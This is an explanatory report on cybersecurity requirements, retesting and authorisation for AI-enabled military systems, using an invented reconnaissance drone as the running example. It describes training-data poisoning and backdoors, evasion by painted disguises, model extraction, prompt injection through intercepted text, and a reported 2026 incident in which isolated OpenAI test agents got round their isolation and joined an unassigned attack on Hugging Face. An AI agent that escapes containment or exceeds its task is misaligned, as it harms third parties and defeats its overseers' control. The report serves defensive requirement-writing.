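# Cybersecurity Requirements and Retesting for AI-Enabled Military Systems

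## Background: cyber properties, tests and permission to operate

An AI-enabled military system is a weapon, vehicle, sensor, network or command system in which at least one function depends on a trained model, meaning software whose behaviour comes from example data. Like any other military computer, it needs protection against attack. A force that buys one normally tests that protection and then has an official accept the remaining risk. Including a model raises the questions of how securing the system differs from securing other military systems, and whether testers must repeat a security test on a schedule after the system passes it.

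Most of the public rules that bear on these questions come from the US Department of Defense (DoD), which has also styled itself the Department of War since September 2025. According to *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs the operational testing of AI-enabled systems, these systems derive their decision logic from patterns in the training data, whereas a person codes the logic of conventional software by hand. A tester therefore usually cannot read the rules and check them. Training is also partly random, so two runs on the same data can produce different models. A test result applies only to the trained version tested and to inputs that resemble those in the test.

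### The model and the machinery around it

The DoD manual defines an AI-enabled system as any software, hardware or tool that runs wholly or partly on AI, which includes both office assistants and missile seekers. Its test procedures cover only some of these systems. They concentrate on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples labeled with the right answers, and they exclude generative AI and reinforcement learning until test methods for those mature.

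The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) divides an AI-enabled system into two parts for security purposes. The AI component is the trained model together with the data and software that run and update it. The infrastructure layer is the computers, operating systems and networks that host the AI component, and the guide likens it to a security wrapper around the model. The infrastructure layer needs an authorisation to operate (ATO), the formal permission that a US defence system must have before it may run. The model does not need an ATO, but it goes through its own cybersecurity assessment, and the results go into the file that the official uses to decide whether to authorise the infrastructure layer. The guide is mostly advice, and DoD organisations may meet the underlying policy in their own way.

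The two parts affect each other. When administrators fix a weakness in the infrastructure layer, the guide calls for data scientists to test the model again in case the fix has affected the model. For instance, an operating-system update might change how a camera driver scales images, so that the model receives slightly different pictures even though nobody has changed the model itself.

### An invented example: the reconnaissance drone

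The running example is an invented system, an unarmed reconnaissance drone that flies over roads with a camera. An onboard computer runs a vehicle-recognition model that marks trucks, cars and armoured vehicles in the images, and a radio link sends the results to a ground station, where an analyst reads them. Every three months a contractor retrains the model on newer images and delivers the new version, which technicians load onto the drone.

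The drone's AI component consists of the recognition model, its training images, the software that prepares camera frames for it and the tools the contractor uses to retrain it. The infrastructure layer consists of the onboard computer, the radio link and the ground station. The DoD's test procedures for AI apply to the drone because the contractor trains the model on labelled images.

Two deployment types in the Department of Defense's guide resemble this drone's. The first is weapon systems, which include autonomous vehicles and whose hardware goes through the full authorisation procedure. The second is small computing devices at the edge of a network, which may have no authorisation of their own and instead enter service under a larger system's file. In either case, the model's assessment goes into the authorisation file that covers the hardware running the model.

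### What security protects

Security engineers group their aims under confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see information, so an enemy should not learn what the drone has photographed or obtain a copy of the model. Integrity means that nobody changes information without authority, whether it is a training image, the model file or a report on its way to the ground station. Availability means that people can get information reliably and on time, so that the analyst learns of a convoy while it is still on the road.

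According to the guide, confidentiality and integrity are often the main concerns for AI systems, although the ranking depends on the mission. Integrity is harder to define for a system that perceives the world through a sensor. For example, an enemy could make a drone's report wrong by painting a misleading pattern on the roof of a truck, without changing a file or breaking into a computer. Checking that every file is intact would not detect this, which is one reason to state security aims as claims about what the system does under attack.

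### Cyber properties

A cyber property is a testable claim about how a system behaves under attack, meaning that some possible result would show the claim to be false. "The recognition model is resilient against adversarial attack" is not testable, because it names no attack, conditions or threshold, and its supporters can explain away any failure. A testable version for the drone might be "In daylight, from a height of 300 metres, printed patterns of up to one square metre on a truck's roof cause the model to miss the truck in less than 1% of the passes in which it would otherwise report it."

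Suppose testers fly 300 passes against trucks with such patterns. If the true rate were exactly 1%, they would expect about three trucks to escape. Ten or more escapes would occur by chance only about once in a thousand such trials, so ten escapes would be good reason to reject the claim. Zero escapes would support the claim, because a system with a true rate of 1% would get through 300 passes without a failure only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). A hundred passes without an escape would be weak evidence, because the same system would achieve that 37% of the time.

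The arithmetic is valid only if the passes are independent and the test patterns are a fair sample of those an enemy would use. The second assumption is weaker, because an enemy looks for the pattern that works best and may later find one that the testers didn't have.

DoD policy already calls for claims of this kind. Under the Department of War's manual *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), which took effect in February, each programme sets up a cyber working group. The group helps write the requirements so that they are measurable and testable, and proposes changes to any that are not. These requirements cover keeping attackers out, detecting an attack, containing it, and recovering critical functions within the time the mission allows. A cyber property can therefore also be a claim about how fast a crew restores a damaged system.

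### Who does what

The programme manager runs the purchase of a system and is responsible for its security, which the Department of Defense describes in its acquisition policy as an intrinsic part of the job. This means writing security tests into the contract, paying for tests and retests over the life of the system, and deciding what to do about the weaknesses that testers find. For an AI-enabled system, the programme manager must also set the criteria that trigger further operational testing after fielding. Even a commercial system needs both a DoD ATO and a DoD programme manager if DoD organisations use it, as the Department explains in an introduction for small businesses.

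The contractor builds the system and tests it first, with government staff at least observing. Under the Department of War's manual, programmes seek contract terms that give the government access to the contractor's laboratories and specify who must fix exploitable weaknesses if the government rejects a system. For the drone, the contractor's work is effectively continuous because a new model arrives every three months.

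Developmental testers work while the system is being designed and built, to find faults early enough to fix them. They must be independent of the system's developers. They may not drop a component from the test plan just because they know it will fail. At acceptance, they recommend whether to take the product or send it back, and the programme manager decides.

Operational testers later assess whether the system is fit for use. They have trained operators use a version close to the final product under realistic conditions and against a simulated enemy. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) restricts the contractor's staff at this stage to the work they would do in real missions, such as maintenance. As a further safeguard for AI, the testers hold back a set of test data that the developers never see, because developers who know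 the test data can tune the model to it, even unintentionally.

A red team plays the attacker in developmental or operational tests. It might try to break into the ground station, slip an altered model into the quarterly delivery or deceive the camera. Other people use its findings as evidence for their decisions, but the red team does not approve or reject anything.

The authorising official accepts the cyber risk on the DoD's behalf and grants, limits or withdraws the ATO. The Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022) sets out the procedure for these decisions. In *Outpaced*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Carroll (2026) treats the compliance process as a major barrier to the military's adoption of commercial technology and reports complaints that it is slow and duplicative. The Department of War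 (2025) announced a new five-phase approach with continuous monitoring in September 2025, but the test manual published five months later still refers to decisions under the 2022 framework.

Authorising officials are not responsible for how well a model performs, but the Department of Defense's guide advises them to take performance figures into account. Performance and security problems are hard to distinguish in a case like the drone's. The failure looks the same to the analyst at the ground station whether the model misses trucks because of fog, which is a performance problem, or because an enemy has painted their roofs, which is a security problem.

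### Retest, reauthorisation and recertification

People often use these words loosely for any renewed check. They refer to different acts, by different people, with different consequences.

| | What happens again | Who decides | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retest | Testers run tests on a system that has already passed them, with the same or new attacks | The programme manager arranges and funds the test; the testers judge the result | Someone repairs the fault or limits its effects, and the testers try again |
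| Reauthorisation | An official decides whether the system may operate at its present level of risk | The authorising official | The system stops, or runs under restrictions |
| Recertification | A certifying body renews a formal statement that a system or supplier meets a named standard | The certifying body | The certificate lapses, along with any permission or contract that depends on it |

A retest provides evidence, but the authorising official decides whether the system may operate. The Department of War's manual requires cyber developmental testing before every authorisation decision, and the programme manager must hand over all current results. If the programme cannot repair a weakness in time, the official may refuse the ATO, or may accept the risk and record the reasons in a plan for dealing with it. A system can therefore hold a valid ATO with known faults. It can also pass every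 test and still be refused an ATO because the remaining risk is too high for the mission.

Certification is a separate process. The Department of Defense (DoD) instruction on operational testing gives airworthiness, safety and interoperability (the ability to exchange data with other systems) as examples of certifications, and leaves it to the programme manager to determine which ones a system needs and when. The instruction also provides for follow-on operational tests after fielding. The grounds for these tests include a modification, a decline in performance, a new operating environment and a new threat, so DoD policy already accepts that an unmodified system may need retesting.

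The drone's quarterly update shows how retesting, reauthorisation and recertification can be needed separately. When a new model arrives in April, testers can retest it by flying the roof-pattern trial again. The authorising official has to judge whether the new model changes the risk enough to need a new ATO decision. The airworthiness certificate is probably unaffected, since the model does not steer the aircraft. The need for a new interoperability certificate is less clear. The DoD requires one before it fields an upgrade to an existing capability, but it is debatable whether a retrained model with the same inputs and outputs counts as an upgrade.

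## Weaknesses that an AI component adds

The drone's onboard computer, radio link and ground station have the same weaknesses as other networked military equipment. The recognition model adds others, because an enemy can influence it through its training data and the scenes in front of the drone's camera, and can learn from the model's outputs.

*AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a National Academies study for the US Air Force, calls the resulting harm AI corruption. The term covers any manipulation of a system's data, hardware or software, deliberate or not, that makes its results missing, wrong or misleading, prevents or degrades its use, or forces it to reveal hidden information from its training. Heavy rain and fog also count as causes. A security requirement needs a narrower scope because it concerns what an enemy can do.

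A system's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can enter it, affect it or take data from it. According to the National Academies, an AI component has the attack surface of ordinary software plus its training data, battlefield inputs, model suppliers and any later retraining.

Ordinary security checks cover little of this extra attack surface. A vulnerability scanner compares the software on a computer with a catalogue of published flaws and might report that the ground station runs an outdated operating system. A trained model is mostly a large file of numbers, and no catalogue lists the numbers that would make it miss a truck. The Department of Defense's guide to AI cybersecurity therefore relies heavily on ATLAS, a catalogue of attack methods against AI from the non-profit organisation MITRE. A requirements writer can use ATLAS to choose which attacks to consider, but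 only testing the particular model can show whether they work against it.

### Poisoned training data and backdoors

In data poisoning, an attacker plants or alters examples in a model's training data. This can create a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose, and then gives the answer the attacker wants. A backdoored version of the drone's model might recognise every armoured vehicle except those with a certain emblem on the roof.

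The attacker must get examples into the training set but doesn't need access to the drone or the finished model. The examples can enter through public image collections. They can also enter through the quarterly retraining if the contractor uses images from recent flights, because the enemy can decide what drives past the camera. The National Academies regard this as an inherent trade-off, since retraining on operational data keeps a model current but also lets the enemy gradually shift its behavior to their advantage.

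Poisoning usually damages integrity, and it damages availability if the trigger makes the output useless. A scan misses poisoning because the software has no flaw and every file matches what the contractor delivered. An accuracy test will probably miss a backdoor too, since testers cannot try every possible trigger.

Earlier researchers generally assumed that a poisoner must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Large models would then be harder to poison, because 0.1% of a huge dataset is still a lot of data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

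The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). They matched the amount of training text to each model's size, using about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text and ran each combination three times, for 72 models in all.

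The poisoned documents trained a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. On 300 test prompts, the team compared the perplexity of each model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text.

Models of every size acquired the backdoor from 250 poisoned documents, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The attack failed with 100 documents. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the 260 billion used to train the largest models. If the attack had required poisoning 0.1% of that text, it would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

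Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing model from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. When they continued training on clean data only, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. A quarterly update with clean data might therefore weaken a backdoor in the drone's model, but it is not a reliable defense.

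The other experiment concerned fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. A defence contractor is more likely to do this than to train a large language model from scratch. The team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The poisoned model also scored about as well on standard benchmarks as an unpoisoned one, so its general performance would not have revealed the attack.

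These results suggest that a requirement should not rely on a percentage limit for unverified training data. A limit of 0.1%, for example, would allow a thousand unverified images in a set of a million. It would be safer to require a recorded origin for every batch of data and a check on each supplier.

It is uncertain how far the findings apply to the drone. An image-recognition model may need more or fewer poisoned examples than a language model. The largest model in the study was small by current standards, and the backdoors were simple. The team did not test whether a backdoor from early training survives later safety training, and did not try to plant documents in a real developer's data.

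### Altered inputs and physical disguise

Evasion takes place after training. The attacker changes the model's input so that the model gives a wrong answer, by altering either the image data or the object in front of the camera. The change can be too small for a person to notice, or it can be obvious, like the painted truck roof.

An attacker can use a physical disguise without access to any computer, as long as they control something the camera will see. Knowing the model makes the disguise easier to design. The National Academies found that existing research covers attacks that need unimpeded access to the model, and judged such attacks unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems with ordinary protections. But they warned that an attack developed on an accessible model may work on a different one. A contractor who builds on a popular public model may therefore let an enemy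 develop attacks on a similar model.

Evasion damages the integrity of the output without changing any files, so a file scanner won't detect it. Tests under normal conditions don't help much either. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on defence uses of civilian research, argues that they provide no evidence about how a model behaves once an enemy is active.

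Researchers have shown that evasion can work. In a demonstration that the National Academies cite, a model classified altered stop signs as speed limit signs. It is much less clear how well such attacks would work in battle. According to *SABER*, a programme summary from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, researchers usually test disguises, poisoning and model theft in simulations or in physical settings far more controlled than a battlefield. DARPA concludes that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings and that the risks to AI-enabled battlefield systems remain "largely unknown".

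Laboratory tests could overstate or understate the danger from a printed pattern. Dust, distance or an awkward viewing angle might spoil a pattern that works in a laboratory. But an enemy could also combine the pattern with smoke or jamming, which laboratory tests often leave out. A good laboratory result would therefore not be enough to support the drone's 1% claim.

The Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) programme is meant to reduce this uncertainty. It is building a red team to attack autonomous ground vehicles and drones that could enter service within one to three years. The programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that people had concentrated too much on the model, when an enemy could also manipulate the surroundings, sensors, data pipeline or links between parts of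 the system.

The plan Bastian described begins with four months of preparation, followed by nine months of work on ground vehicles that includes four exercises. The teams then repeat the process with drones. DARPA does not appear to have published any results yet. The software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million SABER contract in May, so the work will probably continue into 2028.

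Researchers are also building tools for such tests. *RedPhys* (2026) presents a platform for attacking models that perceive or act in the physical world. Earlier red-teaming benchmarks mostly checked whether chatbots produce harmful text, while benchmarks of physical understanding used unaltered images. The platform derives an attack objective from each scene and tests a model and its defences on altered scenes. It checks for functional failures, such as a wrong prediction of an action or a wrong judgement that a task has succeeded.

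Defences against evasion have drawbacks. In adversarial training, developers add attack examples to the training data so that the model learns to handle them. The National Academies found that such defences often reduce ordinary performance and do not work against novel attacks. Another approach, certified robustness, can guarantee that no change inside a limited region of an image will alter the model's answer. This resembles the claim made about the drone, which concerned patterns of up to one square metre. Models with such guarantees have tended to be slower and less accurate, although less so in newer designs.

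A requirements writer should set the security and performance thresholds together. If a contract specifies only how often a drone must detect trucks whose roofs are painted to fool it, the contractor could meet that requirement with a model that reports far too many trucks that aren't there.

### Extraction of the model or its training data

An attacker may want to copy a model or discover its training data. In model inversion, the attacker feeds the model many inputs and uses its outputs to reconstruct some of the training data or learn how the model works. The National Academies warn that this can succeed with only limited access.

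The attacker needs either the model file or access to the running model. Outsiders have little opportunity to submit inputs and see the responses while the drone is in use, since it sends its results to the ground station by radio. If it crashed behind enemy lines, however, someone with the wreck might recover the model file, or run the onboard computer for months and show it as many pictures as they liked.

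The immediate failure is a loss of confidentiality, since training images could reveal which vehicles and places interest the drone's owner. An enemy with a copy of the model can also test disguises in private until one works, which may then lead to a loss of integrity. Even a leak of only the training and test data would help an enemy find inputs that make the model fail.

A scanner could find an unsecured port through which a thief might copy the model file, but it would not detect someone extracting the model by querying it, because each query is a normal use of the system. Limiting the number of queries makes this harder, but doesn't help once the enemy has the hardware. A useful requirement would cover that case separately, such as "A specialist team with a captured drone cannot recover a working copy of the model within 30 days."

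The National Academies caution that too much adversarial training, which is used to defend a model against evasion, may make inversion easier and show an enemy which attacks the developers prepared for. A programme that strengthens its model against evasion should therefore repeat its extraction tests.

### Tampered models from third parties

Most contractors don't build every part of an AI component themselves. They may start from a public model, train it with open-source software and add a purchased dataset. An attacker who tampers with any of these can reach a military system without attacking a military network. The attacker needs upstream access instead, such as an account at a supplier or the trust of an open-source project's maintainers.

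A backdoor in the model compromises integrity first. If the package also contains malicious code, the attacker may be able to steal data, which compromises confidentiality, or shut the system down, which compromises availability.

Scanning works better here than against poisoning. It can find published flaws in the open-source libraries, but not flaws that an enemy has discovered and kept secret, or malicious additions that nobody has noticed yet. The National Academies regard this as a problem with any purchased software, made worse by the complexity of AI packages, which are difficult to test thoroughly.

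A digital signature on a model file can prove that the contractor received the same file that the supplier published, but not that the supplier's training data was clean. Signed files are therefore worth requiring, but the contract also needs to require tests on the delivered version and a record of how the supplier trained the model.

### Hidden instructions in text

Language models have a weakness that the drone's vehicle-recognition model does not. A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker can exploit this by hiding an instruction in the material, which is called prompt injection.

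Suppose the ground station adds a language model that combines the drone's reports with local news and intercepted messages into a daily summary. A sentence in one of those messages might cause the model to leave a particular road out of the summary. An attacker can do this without an account or password if they can put text where the model will read it. A model that interprets images might also follow an instruction written on a roadside sign. According to *RedPhys*, earlier benchmarks did not systematically cover some types of attack, including those that use text in images.

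In this example, the attack compromises the integrity of the summary. It could also compromise confidentiality if the model can send messages, because the hidden instruction might be to forward the reports. A scanner does not detect the attack because the message is ordinary text with no malicious code. Filters can block familiar phrasings, but an attacker can reword the instruction.

A requirement can limit the damage instead of relying on the model to detect every attempt to trick it. For example, it might specify that no text from outside the ground station can cause the model to send data or delete a report without an analyst's approval. The DoD's test procedures for AI exclude generative models, so a programme that adds one has less official guidance on testing such a requirement.

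### Agents that exceed their task

An AI agent is a model connected to software tools that let it run commands, move files or send messages as well as produce answers. An agent can do harm without an outside attacker, using only the access its owner gave it.

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, about 1,200 agents that it had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They used a shared store of software packages, which they could reach with the minimal permissions needed to install software. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

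The investigators came from METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, a research organisation, and spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on other AI agents to analyse the records and acknowledged that those agents were often unreliable. The case is also a limited guide to military systems, because OpenAI had given the agents under investigation hacking problems, some of which were mistakenly impossible to solve. An agent that orders spare parts would have less reason to break into other systems.

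Nevertheless, the incident shows why a scan for known flaws is a poor safeguard against this kind of failure. The agents could exchange messages through the package store without exploiting a bug, because its makers had not designed it to prevent users from communicating. An agent's actions may damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its owner's systems or someone else's, depending on what it can reach.

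The requirements for an agent should therefore cover its permissions as well as the quality of its answers. A testable claim might be that the maintenance agent cannot send data to any computer outside an approved list, whatever commands it issues. The network can enforce that limit even if the model behaves unexpectedly.

### How much of this is new

The National Academies warn against neglecting ordinary security to concentrate on these attacks. They judge that older threats, including software flaws, insiders, network attacks and compromised suppliers, "frequently dominate" the new ones. They reason that an attacker who breaks into the ground station can replace the model or change its reports directly. That may be much easier than designing a pattern that fools the camera.

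An expert committee made this judgement in 2023, before agents became common, and the chapter supports it with argument rather than a count of real attacks. But the state of ordinary security in American weapons makes the judgement plausible.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied test reports and interviewed officials from nine major programmes for its 2018 report *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*. It found that most weapon systems under development had major vulnerabilities and that the DoD probably did not know how extensive the problem was.

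GAO's follow-up three years later, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021), found more cyber testing during development but serious gaps in contracts. Three of the five programmes it reviewed had awarded contracts with no cybersecurity requirements. Contractors have to deliver only what a contract specifies, so these omissions weaken the government's position when testers find a fault. The Army has since issued guidance on the problem. The Navy and Marine Corps had not done so by May 2026, and the Navy expected to finish its new instruction by the end of fiscal year 2028.

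GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that fewer major programmes completed key cybersecurity assessments before the relevant programme event than in the previous year. Among programmes on a faster route meant to take no more than five years, four of 19 had completed the recommended assessments before moving to another route, or planned to, compared with three of 12 the year before. The samples are too small for the change to mean much, but in both years most of these programmes did not plan to finish on time.

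The programme to replace the B-52 bomber's radar, for example, plans to run two key cyber tests after production starts, although the guidance in force during the audit recommended running them during development. Late tests can still find faults, but less time and money remain to repair them.

GAO also found that most programmes were not implementing a strategy for zero trust, an approach in which a system verifies every user and device even inside its own network. Some programmes told GAO that they had started before the requirement existed or that their systems had no network connection. The National Academies recommended zero trust for all of the Air Force's AI-enabled systems and expected it to cover much, if not all, of their attack surface.

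The GAO's figures cover weapon programmes in general, so they do not show whether AI-enabled systems are more or less secure. However, they suggest that an enemy will often find other parts of a system easier to attack than the model. A programme with an unpatched ground station should probably patch it before paying for an elaborate trial of printed patterns designed to fool the model.

Ordinary security would not stop some of the new attacks. Zero trust can verify that a picture came from the drone's own camera, but not that the roof of the truck in the picture hasn't been altered to deceive the model. It can also confirm who supplied a batch of training images, but not that the images are safe to learn from. The National Academies accept that camouflage and deception remain possible even with strong cyber defences. Their argument is a good reason to deal with conventional weaknesses first,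 but it does not justify leaving the AI-specific ones out of the requirements.

The mixture of old and new also affects who should do the testing. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, presents AI red-teaming as a specialised development of cyber red-teaming. *AI Integrity* (2026), which concerns backdoors in the models of leading AI companies, recommends separate exercises for cyber red teams and machine-learning specialists because their skills differ. Cyber red teams typically lack experience of attacking models, while machine-learning specialists may lack the skills of a state's hackers.

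Separate exercises would be easier to staff, but they could miss attacks that combine the two skills. An enemy might break into the contractor's network to poison the drone's next update. At least one exercise should follow such an attack from beginning to end.

The table sorts the main considerations by how much an AI component changes them. Armies have always used camouflage, but disguise counts as changed because a pattern that would not fool a person may fool a model. If it does, it will probably fool every drone that runs the same version.

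| Consideration | Status | What a requirements writer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data and learned backdoors | New | Require a recorded origin for all training data, including data for updates |
| Instructions hidden in text | New | Limit what a language model can do in response to outside text |
| Unauthorised actions by an agent | New | Set limits on its access that hold whatever the model does |
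| Camouflage and deception | Changed | State the size of the disguise, the conditions and the acceptable failure rate |
| Theft of secrets | Changed | Cover what an enemy could learn from the model's answers or from captured hardware |
| Suppliers | Changed | Apply supply-chain checks to models and datasets as well as software |
| Red-team skills | Changed | Require experience in both network intrusion and attacks on models |
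| Software flaws, passwords and network defences | Unchanged | Apply the same requirements as for any other military system |
| Cybersecurity terms in contracts | Unchanged | Include requirements, acceptance criteria and a method of verification before award |
| Early testing | Unchanged | Schedule tests while there is still time and money to repair faults |

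## Which security requirements apply, and to whom

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets American defence policy, requires the DoD to deal with many of these attacks. It became law on 18 December 2025. Its two main provisions on AI security, sections 1512 and 1513, instruct the Secretary of Defense to write a policy for the department and rules for its contracts. The drone's programme manager must follow the policy. The provisions do not bind contractors directly, but the drone's contractor must do what its contract requires.

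### A policy for the whole department

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (AGORA, 2025) gave the Secretary 180 days to develop and implement a department-wide policy on the security and governance of AI. This requirement does not distinguish between AI that the DoD buys and AI that it builds.

The policy must address threats specific to AI, of which Congress named seven: model tampering, model extraction, prompt injection, attacks through suppliers, data leakage, malicious code hidden in a saved model file, and jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its rules. The policy must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, and apply security measures throughout a system's life.

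This list suits language models better than it suits the drone, because it leaves out evasion, such as a pattern painted on a truck's roof. The list is not exhaustive, and the policy's standards must protect systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation", which could include a painted roof. But a programme manager who used the seven threats as a checklist would miss evasion.

Congress also ordered the Secretary to review how well the DoD's existing AI security practices work and to report to the House and Senate armed services committees by 31 August 2026. The report must identify gaps in protection and assess the risks of AI software that staff use with or without permission, including models from companies in foreign countries of concern. It must also list any extra powers or money that the DoD needs.

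The deadline for the policy was 16 June 2026. It is unclear whether the DoD met that deadline or the one for the report. Section 1512 does not require anyone to publish either document, so the lack of a public copy would not prove that the DoD had missed a deadline. The DoD's July 2025 AI guide is not a substitute for the policy, because it predates the law and lets its users choose the safeguards. A programme manager should ask the DoD's Chief Information Officer which policy is in force and cite it by date in the contract.

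### Security rules for AI that the DoD buys

According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the Secretary must develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI that the DoD acquires. The Secretary must then make contractors follow the framework by amending the DoD's standard contract rules or taking similar action.

The framework covers the AI system and everything involved in developing and deploying it. This includes source code, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training data, details of the training methods and the software that evaluates the model. For the drone, it would cover the contractor's image collection and retraining tools as well as the model file on the aircraft.

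Evaluation software is easy to overlook. If an enemy altered the program that scores the drone's model, a version with a backdoor could pass. Stealing a copy of the program would show the enemy which attacks the testers try.

The contract rules apply to any organisation that has a contract or other agreement with the DoD and develops, deploys, stores or hosts the AI under that agreement. A cloud company that stores the drone's training images under a DoD contract would clearly be covered. A small firm that labels images for the contractor might not be, because its agreement is with the contractor. Unless the new rules settle this, the drone's contract should require the contractor to apply the same security terms to its subcontractors.

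The framework must address insider threats, staff training, supply chains, tampering, theft and accidental exposure. Section 1513 lists data poisoning as a supply-chain risk, while section 1512 does not mention it. Neither section mentions evasion, and it is debatable whether painting a truck to mislead the system that photographs it counts as "adversarial tampering" with that system.

#### More protection for more dangerous losses

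The framework's security requirements must be proportionate to the harm that theft of the technology, or tampering with it, would do to national security or foreign policy. Congress did not set the number of levels, but the strictest must give protection similar to that of national security systems. Federal law defines these as systems that handle classified information or serve purposes such as intelligence, weapons and the command of forces.

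Since October 2023, the Department of Defense has required its organisations to apply the safeguards published for national security systems to their other systems as well, according to its AI guide. Section 1513 would extend comparable protection to contractors, who often hold the training data and model weights.

The framework must give priority to the most capable AI systems, which are likely to interest skilled attackers most. A large general-purpose model that a company hosts for the DoD is an obvious candidate. The drone's model has one narrow task and would probably belong at a lower level, although an enemy could use a copy to design disguises. The rules must also be narrowly tailored to the work each contractor does, so a company that only stores encrypted images should not have to meet the same requirements as the one that trains the model.

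#### Security against delay

The Secretary must weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development and deployment against the benefit of reducing security risks. Suppose a proposed rule required a four-week extraction test on each new version of the drone's model. With a new version every 13 weeks, the drone would run an older model about 30% of the time while testers examined its replacement. The older model might miss a vehicle the enemy had recently introduced. A two-day check of each version and a full test once a year might be a better compromise.

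The Secretary has this duty when writing the rules. It probably would not excuse a contractor who skipped a requirement in a signed contract to avoid delay.

#### Monitoring without a retest interval

The framework must cover continuous monitoring and incident reporting, and include an evaluation of commercial monitoring products. Section 1513 sets no interval for retesting, and section 1512 requires testing standards but does not specify how often to test.

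Monitoring and retesting find different problems. Monitoring might reveal that someone was copying the drone's model from the contractor's server, but not that a new roof pattern could fool the model, unless an enemy used the pattern and an analyst noticed. The Secretary could still set a retest interval in the contract rules, and a programme manager could put one in the drone's contract without waiting for those rules.

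Congress set no deadline for the framework, which must include a plan with timelines, costs and measures of progress. It did require the Secretary to update the congressional defence committees on the framework's status by 16 June 2026. As with section 1512, it is unclear whether the DoD delivered the update.

#### Related provisions

Section 1533 orders the DoD to set up a team from across the department to oversee the assessment of AI models. The team must develop an assessment framework with performance standards, testing procedures and security requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Sections 1513 and 1533 could therefore each produce a framework with security requirements for the same model, and a contractor would benefit from having those requirements in a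 single list.

Section 1532 bans the DoD from using or acquiring certain AI systems, including those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, although the Secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as research. The drone's contractor should therefore check the origin of any public model before building on it. Section 6601 directs the National Security Agency to develop guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states.

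### Contractor certification and its suspension

Congress told the Secretary to build the section 1513 framework onto existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), as far as feasible. CMMC checks whether defence contractors protect sensitive government information on their own networks. It certifies the contractor and does not test how well the drone's model recognises trucks.

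CMMC has three levels. At Level 1, which covers the least sensitive information, contractors assess themselves every year. At Level 2, depending on the contract, they either assess themselves or use an independent assessor every three years. Government assessors conduct the Level 3 assessments, also every three years. A senior company official must confirm each year that the company still complies.

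A contractor that greatly changes its network, for example through a merger, needs a new CMMC assessment before its three-year certificate expires. Retraining a model on the same computers would not normally require one, so the drone would receive 12 new models during those three years without reassessment.

The DoD introduced the scheme in phases. Phase 1 began in November 2025 and relies mainly on self-assessment. Phase 2 would have required independent assessments for many contracts from 10 November 2026, but the DoD suspended it in July. According to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026), government research had suggested that the requirements would drive many businesses out of defence work. Stanciuc's *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (2026) reports that the DoD cited prohibitive costs and a shortage of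 assessors.

A task force had 60 days to review the whole scheme and recommend changes. It was still working on 31 August, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026).

Contractors still have to protect the information. The DoD kept the self-assessments (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*) and continued to enforce the underlying standard, NIST Special Publication 800-171 Revision 2. Executives at companies that manage contractors' computer systems said the same in *CMMC Is ‘Not Dead’ Despite Pause On Next Phase Of Requirements* (Alspach, 2026). They have a commercial interest in continued compliance work, but the DoD's position supports them.

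Section 1513 remains in force despite the suspension. The Secretary can still put AI security requirements into contracts without CMMC, because Congress asked for the requirements to be linked to CMMC only where feasible. However, the DoD has lost an existing way to check compliance. If the drone's contractor reports that only five employees can change the training images, an independent assessor may never verify that claim. The programme manager could instead add a contract term that lets government staff inspect the training network.

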